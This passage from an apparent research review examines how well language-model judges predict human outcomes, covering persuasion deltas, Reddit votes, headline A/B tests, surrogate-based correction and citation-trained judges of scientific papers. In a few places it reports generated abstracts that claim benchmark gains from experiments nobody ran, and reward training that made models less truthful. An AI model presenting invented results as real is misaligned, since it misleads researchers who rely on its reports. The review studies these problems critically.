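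One system in the review, Ruffle&Riley, engaged learners more than reading did but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning. This shows that a session can go well by one measure without teaching more, although the measure here was engagement, not a judge's score. Validating a judge of tutoring would mean comparing its score for each session with how much that student learned.

Judges' ratings of counselling sessions also need to be compared with clients' recovery. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a study in which models rated the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 online sessions. When GPT-4 was given detailed guidelines and wrote out its reasoning, its ratings had a correlation of about 0.50 with those of human experts. This correlation measures agreement about the relationship, so it doesn't show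 whether the clients of highly rated counsellors recovered better.

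## Whether judges predict how readers respond

A judge that reads a post or a headline has to predict readers' responses from the text alone, whereas a sales conversation includes the customer's replies. Researchers can check these predictions where readers leave a record, such as a changed opinion, a vote or a click.

### Replies that changed someone's mind

Members of ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta symbol (Δ). In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used these deltas to test eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answered the same post but only one earned a delta. They showed each model one reply at a time and asked it to say, as the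 original poster, whether the reply had changed its view.

The models were wrong on between 41.1% (GPT-5.5) and 46.1% (GPT-4o-mini) of replies, while random guessing would be wrong on 50%. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half of the replies had earned a delta, kappa here equals twice the accuracy minus one.

The prompt strongly affected how easily a model was persuaded. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of replies when it played the poster, but about 20% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. Its error rate hardly changed (45.6% and 46.8%), so the observer prompt made it accept fewer replies without making it better at telling the two kinds of reply apart. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. Two reasonable prompts could therefore produce very different estimates of the share of readers a message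 will persuade.

Chen and colleagues also measured which features of a post or reply were associated with persuasion. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was linked to a higher chance of persuasion, and one below 1 to a lower chance.

| Feature | People | Models playing the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Link in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
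| Definite words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists in the reply | 1.06 | 1.05 |

People and models agree on the strongest cue, length. They disagree most clearly about novelty. Posters were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. The paper's abstract also lists formatting among the things models favour, but the estimated effect of formatting is almost the same for posters and models. Only the models' estimate was statistically significant, probably because it pools the judgements of eight models.

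Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of models, but there were only about 60 such replies. The evidence is firmer for the roughly 900 replies that combined argument, emotion and an appeal to credibility, which persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of models.

Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. A reply without a delta may have persuaded the poster after more discussion, and a delta can mark anything from a small concession to a complete reversal. The study also doesn't compare the models with people making the same predictions, so it can't show how much better a judge could do. But the models agreed with one another (kappas between 0.19 and 0.55) more than with the posters. They seem to judge persuasiveness by similar criteria.

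The study is not a good test of reasoning before a verdict, because it required models to give their verdict before their justification, though some may have reasoned internally first. It also never asked a model to judge both replies together, which was the easier task in Landesberg's results on choosing between answers.

### Votes and comments

Deltas are rare, while social media sites collect enormous numbers of votes. These votes are free for researchers and reflect people's natural reactions to humour, tone and relevance, which a rubric can easily miss. This makes them attractive for training a judge of conversation.

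In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a billion-parameter scalar reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. The model reads a post, the comment being answered and some competing replies, and outputs the probability that a new reply is "rewarding". A reply counts as rewarding if its score, roughly upvotes minus downvotes, is at least 40% of the score of the comment it answers.

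The model was right on 70.8% of comments it had not seen in training. A model that always gave the more common answer would be right on 50% to 66% of them, because the reported accuracy and F1 score together imply that between 37% and 66% of the comments were rewarding.

A vote count mixes how much readers liked a comment with how many of them saw it:

score ≈ readers × (share who vote up − share who vote down)

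Suppose two replies to a comment with a score of 100 are equally good, and each gets net upvotes from 5% of its readers. The first appears within minutes and 1,000 people read it, so it scores 50 and counts as rewarding. The second appears the next day and 200 people read it, so it scores 10 and does not. Dividing by the parent comment's score corrects for the size of the community but not for timing. It also means that a reply to a comment with a score of 2 counts as rewarding with a score of 1, which is where Reddit comments start.

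Scott and Roberts found support for this concern when they trained a second reward model that also received details such as the community, the time of posting and the author. It predicted votes better, but the language models trained with it did worse on tests of humour and sentiment. Some predictors of votes evidently lie outside the text, and learning them does not help a model write a better reply.

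Votes can also express agreement, so a reply that repeats what a community already believes may beat a correct one that contradicts it. Language models trained with Scott and Roberts' reward became less truthful in every condition, including when trained on ordinary chat data with no Reddit text. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself is responsible, but they would need to train the same models with a different reward to rule out a general side effect of the training. The benefits were also small. A 7-billion-parameter model's humour score rose from 0.512 to between 0.528 and 0.535.

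Before giving its verdict, a judge could instead reason about how an audience would react. In *Community-Aware Assessment of Social Textual Engagement and Resonance*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called MEDEA to do this for videos on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. MEDEA reads a video's title, tags, transcript and selected frames, writes comments that different kinds of viewer might leave, and then decides whether the video is high-quality.

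Most of the training videos had no expert label, so Li and colleagues made one from the comments that another model wrote for each video:

z = (supportive comments − critical comments) / √(all comments)

A video counted as high-quality if z was at least 1.5. Thirteen supportive comments and five critical ones meet that threshold, with a z of 1.89, but twelve and six give only 1.41. Reinforcement learning on 3,000 videos with expert labels then rewarded correct verdicts, varied comments and comments that resembled those of real viewers.

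The test set has 1,485 videos, of which experts rated about 28% as good or excellent. The table shows how well four versions of the model found them:

| Training | Simulated comments first? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying examples | No | 0.377 | 0.787 | 0.510 |
| Copying examples | Yes | 0.398 | 0.750 | 0.520 |
| Reinforcement learning as well | No | 0.504 | 0.362 | 0.421 |
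| Reinforcement learning as well | Yes | 0.603 | 0.705 | 0.650 |

Simulating viewers made almost no difference before reinforcement learning improved the simulation, but it made a large difference afterward. Prompting a model without this training to simulate viewers was unreliable. GPT-5.2's F1 score was 0.506 without reasoning, 0.555 with its ordinary reasoning, and 0.360 when it had to imagine viewers' comments. Simulating viewers also takes much more computation, since MEDEA writes about 1,256 tokens per video and the version that answers directly writes about six.

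MEDEA provides the best evidence here that reasoning about an audience can help a judge, but it predicts the opinion of well-informed raters rather than popularity. Its labels came from professional content reviewers who had read viewers' comments. Li and colleagues deliberately avoided view counts, which depend on recommendations and sensational titles. Nobody has shown that MEDEA's simulated comments would help predict votes or views.

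Developers don't need to work out who saw a text if they use reactions from someone who certainly read it. If the lamp customer writes back that the shop still hasn't mentioned her refund, she has read the reply and found it lacking. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 cases in which a user's next message to a chatbot showed whether the last answer was good. Like KARMA's, these models give a score without reasoning.

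Users' reactions in follow-up messages are scarce and sometimes misleading. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, about 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Users also complained when a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels in only 572 such cases. Without those corrections, their smaller model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% when it should have preferred a proper refusal, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% when the request was harmless and it should have preferred a helpful answer.

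### Predicting the results of experiments

A randomised experiment controls for timing and exposure. If a website shows each visitor one of two headlines at random, both headlines reach the same mix of readers over the same period. If the headlines' clicks then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the headlines.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) describes an encouraging early study by Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the measured effects in many social-science experiments. Some of those experiments took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their results.

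Predicted effects can correlate strongly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. If three treatments raise an outcome by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 0.39, 0.78 and 1.17, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is less than half the true effect. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) cites a review of over 100 simulation studies in which models often got the direction of an effect right but were far less reliable about its size. It also cites two 2026 studies in which simulated users matched the direction of the effect in 70% to 80% of past website experiments.

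The most useful public data for testing whether judges predict readers' responses come from Upworthy, a news site that ran thousands of headline experiments between 2013 and 2015 and recorded how often visitors saw and clicked each version. Persson and colleagues used 417 of these tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, to predict each headline's click rate. The model could reply only with a number, and they averaged ten replies per headline.

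Phrasing the headline as a question reduced clicks by about 11.6 per 10,000 views. The model correctly predicted a drop, but put it at 4.5, which is 39% of the real effect. That percentage comes from one feature of headlines and one small model, so it isn't a general measure of how much of an effect language models recover.

Newer models do better on the same archive, although the available comparison measures something different. Jung and An tested whether models could pick the more-clicked headline in 2,892 pairs from late 2014 and 2015. Some models were only asked, while others first trained on clicks from earlier experiments:

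| Method | Trained on clicks? | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53.7% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Yes | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 72.1% |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings | Yes | about 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on shares of clicks | Yes | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click counts | Yes | 87.4% |

Opus 5.5 is a far stronger model than Qwen3-8B and did much better when prompted, but it still did worse than a simple classifier trained on clicks. Training Qwen3-8B on clicks improved its accuracy by more than 30 points. Jung and An report that even a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on clicks did better than every model they only prompted.

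In one pair, the headline "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had a click rate of 0.27%, while the other, which began "She says this superhero has a mental illness", reached 1.20%. Opus 5.5 and the untrained Qwen3-8B both chose the Batman headline. Jung and An selected this pair because both models were wrong, but the untrained Qwen model also favoured questions in general. Its error was worse than that of gpt-4o-mini, which got the direction right.

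These accuracy figures would be lower for a typical experiment, because Jung and An used only pairs with a clear difference in clicks, which they found in 67% of the test experiments. When the best model had to pick the top headline from a whole set, about four on average, it succeeded 47% of the time.

Asking a model to imagine several kinds of reader can make its predictions worse. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten demographic personas with a prompt describing a generic reader, using 30 scores per headline for each. In 188 experiments chosen because they had a clear winner, GPT-4.1 picked the winning headline 61.7% of the time with the generic reader and 42.0% with the panel. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 54.8% and 39.1%. Maiorano tested only one set of personas, so a better panel might do well. In a less controlled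 comparison on Reddit votes, the panel did better than the generic reader.

Training on behaviour helps only as far as the text influences that behaviour. In Jung and An's other tests, training improved predictions of likes on short videos by 20 points. For clicks on news recommendations, the trained model only matched an untrained one that was given the reader's history. No text-only method did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

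### Correcting predictions with past experiments

A judge whose predictions are consistently too small could still be useful if someone knew how to scale them up. Persson and colleagues treat the model's prediction as a surrogate, a term from medicine for a quick measurement that stands in for a slower outcome. They estimate how predictions relate to human behaviour in past experiments, then apply that relationship to a new experiment.

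Let Y be what a person does, such as clicking, and Y* the model's prediction of Y. W is the headline version, 0 or 1, and X is background information such as the headline's length. P is 0 for the calibration sample, which has both human outcomes and predictions, and 1 for the new experiment, which has only predictions.

The first step is to fit human outcomes to the predictions in the calibration sample. This gives a function μ, the average human outcome for each combination of background and prediction:

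μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*, P = 0]

The next step is to have the same model, with the same prompt and settings, predict the outcome for both versions in the new experiment, and to put each prediction through μ. The estimated effect τ is the difference between the two averages:

τ = E[μ(X, Y*) | W = 1, P = 1] − E[μ(X, Y*) | W = 0, P = 1]

This equals the effect on people if two conditions hold. Surrogacy means that once the prediction and the background are known, the version of the headline gives no further information about what people do:

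Y ⊥ W | X, Y*

(The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".) Comparability means that the relationship between predictions and human outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the calibration sample:

Y ⊥ P | X, Y*

The new predictions also have to fall within the range covered by the old ones, because otherwise μ has nothing to go on.

The proof takes three steps. The average outcome for a version can always be calculated by first averaging over people with the same prediction, then averaging over the predictions:

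E[Y | X, W = w] = E[ E[Y | X, Y*, W = w] | X, W = w ]

Surrogacy allows W to be dropped from the inner average, because it adds nothing once Y* is known:

= E[ E[Y | X, Y*] | X, W = w ]

Comparability then allows the inner average to be replaced by μ, which came from the old experiments:

= E[ μ(X, Y*) | X, W = w, P = 1 ]

Averaging over X and subtracting version 0 from version 1 gives the formula for τ. The model's predictions can be inaccurate as long as they contain the information about the headline that matters for clicks, in a form that can be translated using past data.

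### How the correction can fail

Suppose that in past experiments, headlines with a predicted click rate of 1.0% actually got 0.8%, and those with a predicted 1.2% got 1.3%. A straight line through these points is

actual rate = 2.5 × predicted rate − 1.7

with both rates in per cent. In a new test, the model predicts 1.10% for headline A and 1.16% for headline B. The raw predictions give B a lead of 0.06 points. The corrected rates are 1.05% and 1.20%, which give it a lead of 0.15. What really happens depends on the two conditions:

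| What happens in the new test | A's real rate | B's real rate | Real lead of B | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 1.05% | 1.20% | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| B puts readers off in a way the model missed | 1.05% | 0.95% | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Clicks now rise only one point per predicted point | 1.05% | 1.11% | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| All click rates fall by 0.3 points | 0.75% | 0.90% | +0.15 | +0.15 |

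In the second row, surrogacy fails. Headline B might name someone whose reputation collapsed after the model's training ended, so the prediction misses something that affects clicks. The site would then choose the wrong headline, and more predictions from the same model would not help. In the third row, comparability fails because readers have become less responsive to whatever the model is detecting. Comparability also fails in the last row, but the error is the same for both headlines and cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

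Random variation in the model's answers causes a separate problem, because it hides the relationship that μ is supposed to learn. In the simplest linear case, the corrected effect shrinks by a factor of

R = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / K)

where K is the number of predictions averaged for each headline. If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, one prediction recovers 20% of the effect and an average of ten recovers 71%.

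The correction partly worked on the question headlines. A straight-line fit raised the share of the effect recovered from 39% to 48%, and two more flexible methods, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, raised it to 68% and 62%. These estimates are imprecise, and the random forest's result is roughly compatible with recovering anything from a sixth of the effect to all of it. Persson and colleagues say the two flexible methods close the gap because the remaining difference is not statistically significant, but estimates this imprecise could fail to detect a large gap.

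Upworthy was also a favourable case. *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, from Spotify, where Persson and colleagues work, calls it near-ideal for the method because the versions are short texts of one kind and thousands of similar experiments are available for calibration. Responses to a change in a page's layout or a price would be much harder to predict. The correction is least trustworthy for new kinds of change, where avoiding a real experiment would also save the most.

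Past experiments can reveal some failures of surrogacy, because if it holds, the average difference between real and corrected outcomes should be zero for each version. Persson and colleagues fitted the correction on earlier Upworthy tests and checked it on later ones. The straight line missed by 3.8 standard errors, and the flexible methods missed by 1.6 and 1.4. However, they averaged over both versions together, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the correction is 0.1 points too low for A and 0.1 too high for B, the average error is zero but the estimated effect is wrong by 0.2.

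Passing the check on old treatments doesn't guarantee success on a new one. In one simulation, a correction learned from two treatments gave an estimate of about 0.58 for the effect of a third, when the true effect was 0.72, because the new treatment affected people in a way the predictions did not capture.

### Checking judges against users

The same correction works for a judge that scores text instead of predicting clicks. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) collect trusted labels for a small share of a system's answers and use them to learn how to convert judge scores to the trusted scale. The conversion never maps a higher judge score to a lower trusted score, and it can take an answer's length into account. For each new system, they collect a few more trusted labels and test whether the average error is still zero. If it isn't, they recalibrate or decline to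 report how good the system is.

They tested this with 4,961 prompts and five systems, one of which gave deliberately unhelpful answers. With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the corrected scores ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. Without correction, the 95% confidence intervals for absolute quality missed the true value in all 50 runs. The check also worked on the unhelpful system, whose answers were on average 0.31 points worse than their corrected scores implied.

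The trusted labels came from GPT-5, though, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can imitate an expensive one, not that either predicts what users do. The ranking test was also partly easy, because four of the ten possible pairs include the unhelpful system. The method could be used with any trusted outcome. The lamp shop could use the share of customers who write again about their refund, and check a new support system on a few hundred customers before relying on the judge's scores for it.

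Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends a similar check that needs no new labels. A company that has already run experiments on users can have its judge compare the versions tested, then see whether the version the judge preferred did better. Spotify still recommends basing the final decision on the experiment, and uses judges to discard weak ideas beforehand. Its teams roll back about 42% of experiments because they harm a secondary measure, for example by shortening sessions or causing more crashes, and a judge cannot detect crashes by reading a recommendation.

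Spotify doesn't report how often its judges' preferences have matched users' behaviour. A company would need many completed experiments to measure this. A judge that preferred the winner in 26 of 40 experiments would be right 65% of the time, but flipping a coin for each experiment would do at least as well about 4% of the time. The company would also have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the judge.

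## Judges trained on citations to assess research

A headline test ends within days, but researchers can take years to find out which papers mattered. Because papers normally cite the work they build on, citations provide a record of which ones mattered. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train Scientific Judge, a reasoning judge that reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations.

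The researchers call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their argument for it draws on the philosopher David Hume's view that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citation counts resemble such a verdict because they add up many specialists' decisions that a paper was worth using. They are also free to collect and cover far more fields than any one expert knows well.

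### Turning citation counts into pairs

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv by the end of 2024. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so the team paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates. They kept a pair only if their citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

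During GRPO training, the judge wrote eight judgements of each pair of papers. Each judgement received a reward of 1 if it named the more-cited paper and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasons it gave.

The main test has 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. Here the counts had to differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count, so the winner always has at least twice as many citations as the loser. Some invented pairs show how much stricter this is:

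| Citations of the two papers | Gap | Allowed in training? | Allowed in the main test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 75 | 25 (25%) | No | No |
| 20 and 12 | 8 (40%) | Yes | No |
| 100 and 60 | 40 (40%) | Yes | No |
| 64 and 32 | 32 (50%) | Yes | Yes |

The table gives the two-order accuracy (25% by chance) of the best version, built on Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters:

| What the judge predicted | Pairs | Smallest gap allowed | Untrained | Trained |
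|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 32 citations and 50% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 12 or 32 citations, and 50% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review ratings | 611 | Top tenth against bottom tenth | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 96 points and 50% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 24 citations and 75% | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model with no training on citations, scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained judge got 11 more pairs right per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance, so the result is better described as a tie. A tie is still impressive for a fairly small model that anyone can run.

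Some of the 13-point gain on the main test may come from more consistent verdicts rather than better judgement. The untrained model's two-order score of 69.7% is compatible with a single-order accuracy between 69.7%, if its choice never changed with the order of the papers, and 84.9%, if every miss came from such a change. For the trained judge, the range is 82.7% to 91.4%. Because these ranges overlap, the two-order scores alone can't show how much better the judge became at recognising the more-cited paper.

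Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model in the study, scored 5.3%. That is far below chance, so it must usually have picked the same position twice or given no usable answer. Training raised its score to 61.9%, but much of that gain must have come from learning to answer consistently.

### How large gaps affect the scores

The two papers in each pair of the main test differ by at least 32 citations, so every pair contains a fairly successful paper. Many papers never reach 32 citations, and the test doesn't measure how well a judge chooses between two of those. It also leaves out close contests between successful papers, such as one with 100 citations and one with 80. A funding panel's hardest decisions are likely to be of these two kinds.

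The peer-review test is easier still. It uses ratings from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Tong and colleagues first removed papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed, then kept only the top and bottom 10% of the remaining papers from each year. The median rating gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. One pair matched a theoretical paper on graph neural networks, rated 10, with a paper on a sentiment lexicon for Amharic, rated 0. No pair came from near the borderline between acceptance and rejection, so the 88.5% result doesn't show how well the judge would do there.

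A reviewer's rating also differs from a citation because it is an expert's opinion of a finished paper. This test therefore measures agreement with human raters, even though the judge learned from outcomes.

### Quality or fashion

Like votes on Reddit, citation counts depend on the size of the audience as well as on quality, so a paper on a popular topic can get far more citations than an equally good paper on a niche one. A judge trained on these counts could learn to recognise good work, popular topics, or both.

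Transfer to new material is the best evidence that the judge learned something about quality. ICLR reviewers do not set out to rate popularity, yet training on citations brought the judge closer to their ratings. Tong and colleagues also trained a version on computer-science papers only and tested it in other fields, where knowing what is fashionable in computer science should be of little use:

| Field | Untrained | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
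|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% | 84.8% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Other fields | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% | 78.4% |

The version trained only on computer science improved in every field, so some of what it learned is general. But in physics it gained 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 for the version also trained on physics papers. The extra ten points could reflect knowledge of which physics problems matter or of which ones are popular. This gap doesn't appear in every model. Qwen2.5-32B reached 79.1% in physics after training on computer science alone and 79.4% after training on all fields. It started at 60.3%, so both versions may have improved mainly by becoming more consistent.

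The judge's rationales suggest that it relies more on fashion. In a pair from July 2025, it correctly chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper on a framework for extracting information from scientific documents, citing Google's "brand power" and the attention that such launches receive. In a pair from 2015, it preferred a paper on quantum algorithms to one on rotating molecules, partly because quantum computing had since grown explosively, which a reader in 2015 could not have known.

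In one pair that the judge got wrong, a 2024 paper introduced a benchmark and a new method for models that learn new categories over time, and another gave an overview of YOLOv11, the latest version of a popular object-detection system. The judge chose the benchmark paper, reasoning that an overview of someone else's update usually gets cited less than original work, but the overview had more citations. The judge favoured the larger contribution over the more popular paper, and a reward based on citations would have penalised it for that.

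Rationales may not reveal what determined a verdict, but the results on online attention support the same suspicion. Altmetric scores count mentions in news, social media, blogs, policy documents and patents, not scientific quality. Training on citations raised the judge's accuracy on these scores by 8.2 points. Good papers also attract attention, so the judge may have learned something about quality as well as fashion, but the gain would be odd if it had learned only about quality.

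### What the matched controls rule out

Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge simply favours papers by well-known researchers at well-known universities, or papers on busy topics. For the first test, they built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science professor and came from the same subfield and the same three months. For the second, they built 245 pairs from the same subfield and year whose titles and abstracts were similar in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. Across both tests, the trained 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter judges scored between 8.3 and 11.8 points higher than their untrained versions.

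So the judge does more than recognise a famous professor or a broad topic. But the smaller judge gained 19.2 points on the main test, and its gain is at least 7 points smaller under either control. It may have relied partly on the features the controls hold fixed. The control pairs may also differ from the main test's pairs in other ways, since pairs matched by professor only needed a gap of 12 citations.

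Neither control removes every sign of prestige. The judge isn't given a list of authors, but abstracts often include the name of a product or company, and one professor may write one paper with a large company and another with a student. Two papers on the same topic can also differ in how fashionable their methods are. A further check would be to delete the product and company names from the abstracts and see whether accuracy falls.

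The underlying models may also remember older papers from their original training. The judge's rationale for choosing Open3D, a software library from 2018, included a claim about the library's citation count. The 194 pairs of 2025 papers, published after the release of Qwen3-30B, are a good test of this, and accuracy on them still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. But these pairs were matched only by subfield and month, and the pairs matched by professor or topic came from earlier years, so no test ruled out memory, author and topic at the same time.

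Testing on recent papers brings its own limitation. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in its first year, and E means the expected value. The labels for the 2025 papers came from citation counts taken in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. Suppose one paper gets 40, 20, 10, 5 and 5 new citations in its first five years, and another gets 5, 15, 30, 40 and 50. The first leads by 40 to 5 after one year, but the second leads by 140 to 80 after five. A judge trained on the early counts would wrongly learn to prefer the first paper.

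The judge's limits show most clearly on the biology papers, which came from a different preprint site. One paper in each pair had at least four times as many citations as the other, which should have made the test easy. The trained judge still scored only 70.6%, a gain of 5.6 points, or nine pairs.

### What titles and abstracts leave out

An abstract reports findings but gives little means of checking them, so the judge has to take its claims at face value. A flawed proof, a weak comparison or a badly chosen dataset would usually show up only in the full paper. When the judge compared a report on a language model called Kimi k1.5 with a paper on formally verified learning, it gave weight to the report's claim that the model matched OpenAI's o1 on well-known benchmarks.

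That example also shows that Scientific Judge assesses finished research, with abstracts that report the results. Because untried ideas have no results yet, the judge's accuracy on published papers doesn't show how well it can pick promising ones.

### Training an idea generator

Tong and colleagues nevertheless used the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes ideas. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes the title and abstract of a follow-up. It produces eight candidates for each paper, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge compares every candidate with every other. A candidate's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

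A tournament removes the need to score each idea on an absolute scale. The average reward in each group is always 0.5, because every win for one idea is a loss for another. That average can't rise as the ideas improve, so only an outside test can show whether training worked.

For that test, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro judged the trained model's ideas against those of its untrained version by majority vote. The 30-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker won 81.5% of 200 comparisons, and 83.0% on follow-ups to papers from later in the year.

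This is much weaker evidence than the judge's own results, because it isn't based on citations or experiments. The three evaluators answered almost the same question as the judge used in training, which was to predict which paper would have more citations. If all these models overrate the same kind of abstract, the generator could win by learning to write that kind. Tong and colleagues point out that the majority vote was right on 84.4% of their citation pairs, but those pairs were real papers with large citation gaps, while here the evaluators compared invented abstracts by closely related models.

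The proposals also include results that don't exist. In one example, the trained model proposed a new way to encourage language models to explore during training, and claimed in its abstract that the method improved mathematics, coding and scientific problem-solving, though nobody had run those experiments. The untrained model made similar claims in its abstract. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the trained model's idea partly because it was "better-branded".

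Much of the improvement didn't require training the judge on citations. When a Qwen3-4B not trained on citations judged the tournament, the resulting generator won 73.0% of comparisons on the first set and 70.5% on the second. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 and 12.5 points. Scientific Thinker also won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These three models were also the evaluators, so self-preference may have affected the result in either direction.

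### Rewards tied to a research goal

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticise Scientific Judge for comparing papers with different goals. They argue that this makes the judge sensitive to a topic's popularity and to how an abstract describes the results. They had a language model extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer-science papers, leaving out the results. They sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more.

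The reward model takes a goal and an idea and predicts the class without writing any reasoning. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. Its prediction was within one class of the correct one 90.6% of the time.

Their own criticism partly applies to their data. Each goal comes from one paper and appears only with that paper's idea, so the reward model could do well just by learning which goals attract citations. Dividing citations by a paper's age corrects for time but not for the size of its field.

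Kale and colleagues used this reward model to train an idea generator, then asked three language models whether each idea was impactful compared with the real paper's idea. The table shows the share that each evaluator accepted:

| Evaluator | Untrained | After copying real ideas | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
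| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators preferred the generator trained by reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that it did not exploit one model's quirks. But they disagreed about whether copying real ideas had helped, and their acceptance rates for the final generator ranged from 20% to 82%, so the headline figure of 51.7% depends heavily on the choice of evaluators. Kale and colleagues found that the trained generator's ideas were more concrete and technical. One idea also came with a claim of state-of-the-art results on two datasets, although nobody had built the system.

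### What happens when researchers carry out the ideas

Ratings of untested ideas can mislead even when experts give them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea about prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then rated the papers. Other experts had rated the same ideas beforehand, also on a scale from 1 to 10:

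| Quality rated | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On all four measures, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas beforehand but lower afterwards. The final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse. Their scores did, however, fall significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure.

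The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before anyone had run the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting it would then be. Afterwards they could see that one method hardly improved on a basic prompt, that another was expensive to run, and that some experiments lacked obvious comparisons. Changes to the plans explain little of the drop. The researchers replaced proposed studies with human raters with automatic evaluation for six AI ideas, but the overall result was the same when those six were left out.

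On most measures, an idea's first rating was only weakly correlated with its final one, and for the AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. This is the main reason to doubt that Scientific Thinker's win rate would hold up if researchers carried out the ideas, since its evaluators also rated ideas that nobody had tried. The win rate might still hold up, because Si and colleagues studied only a small number of prompting ideas from a 2024 model. Scientific Thinker also competed against another AI model, and the ratings of that model's ideas might fall just as much.

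### Predicting which idea will win

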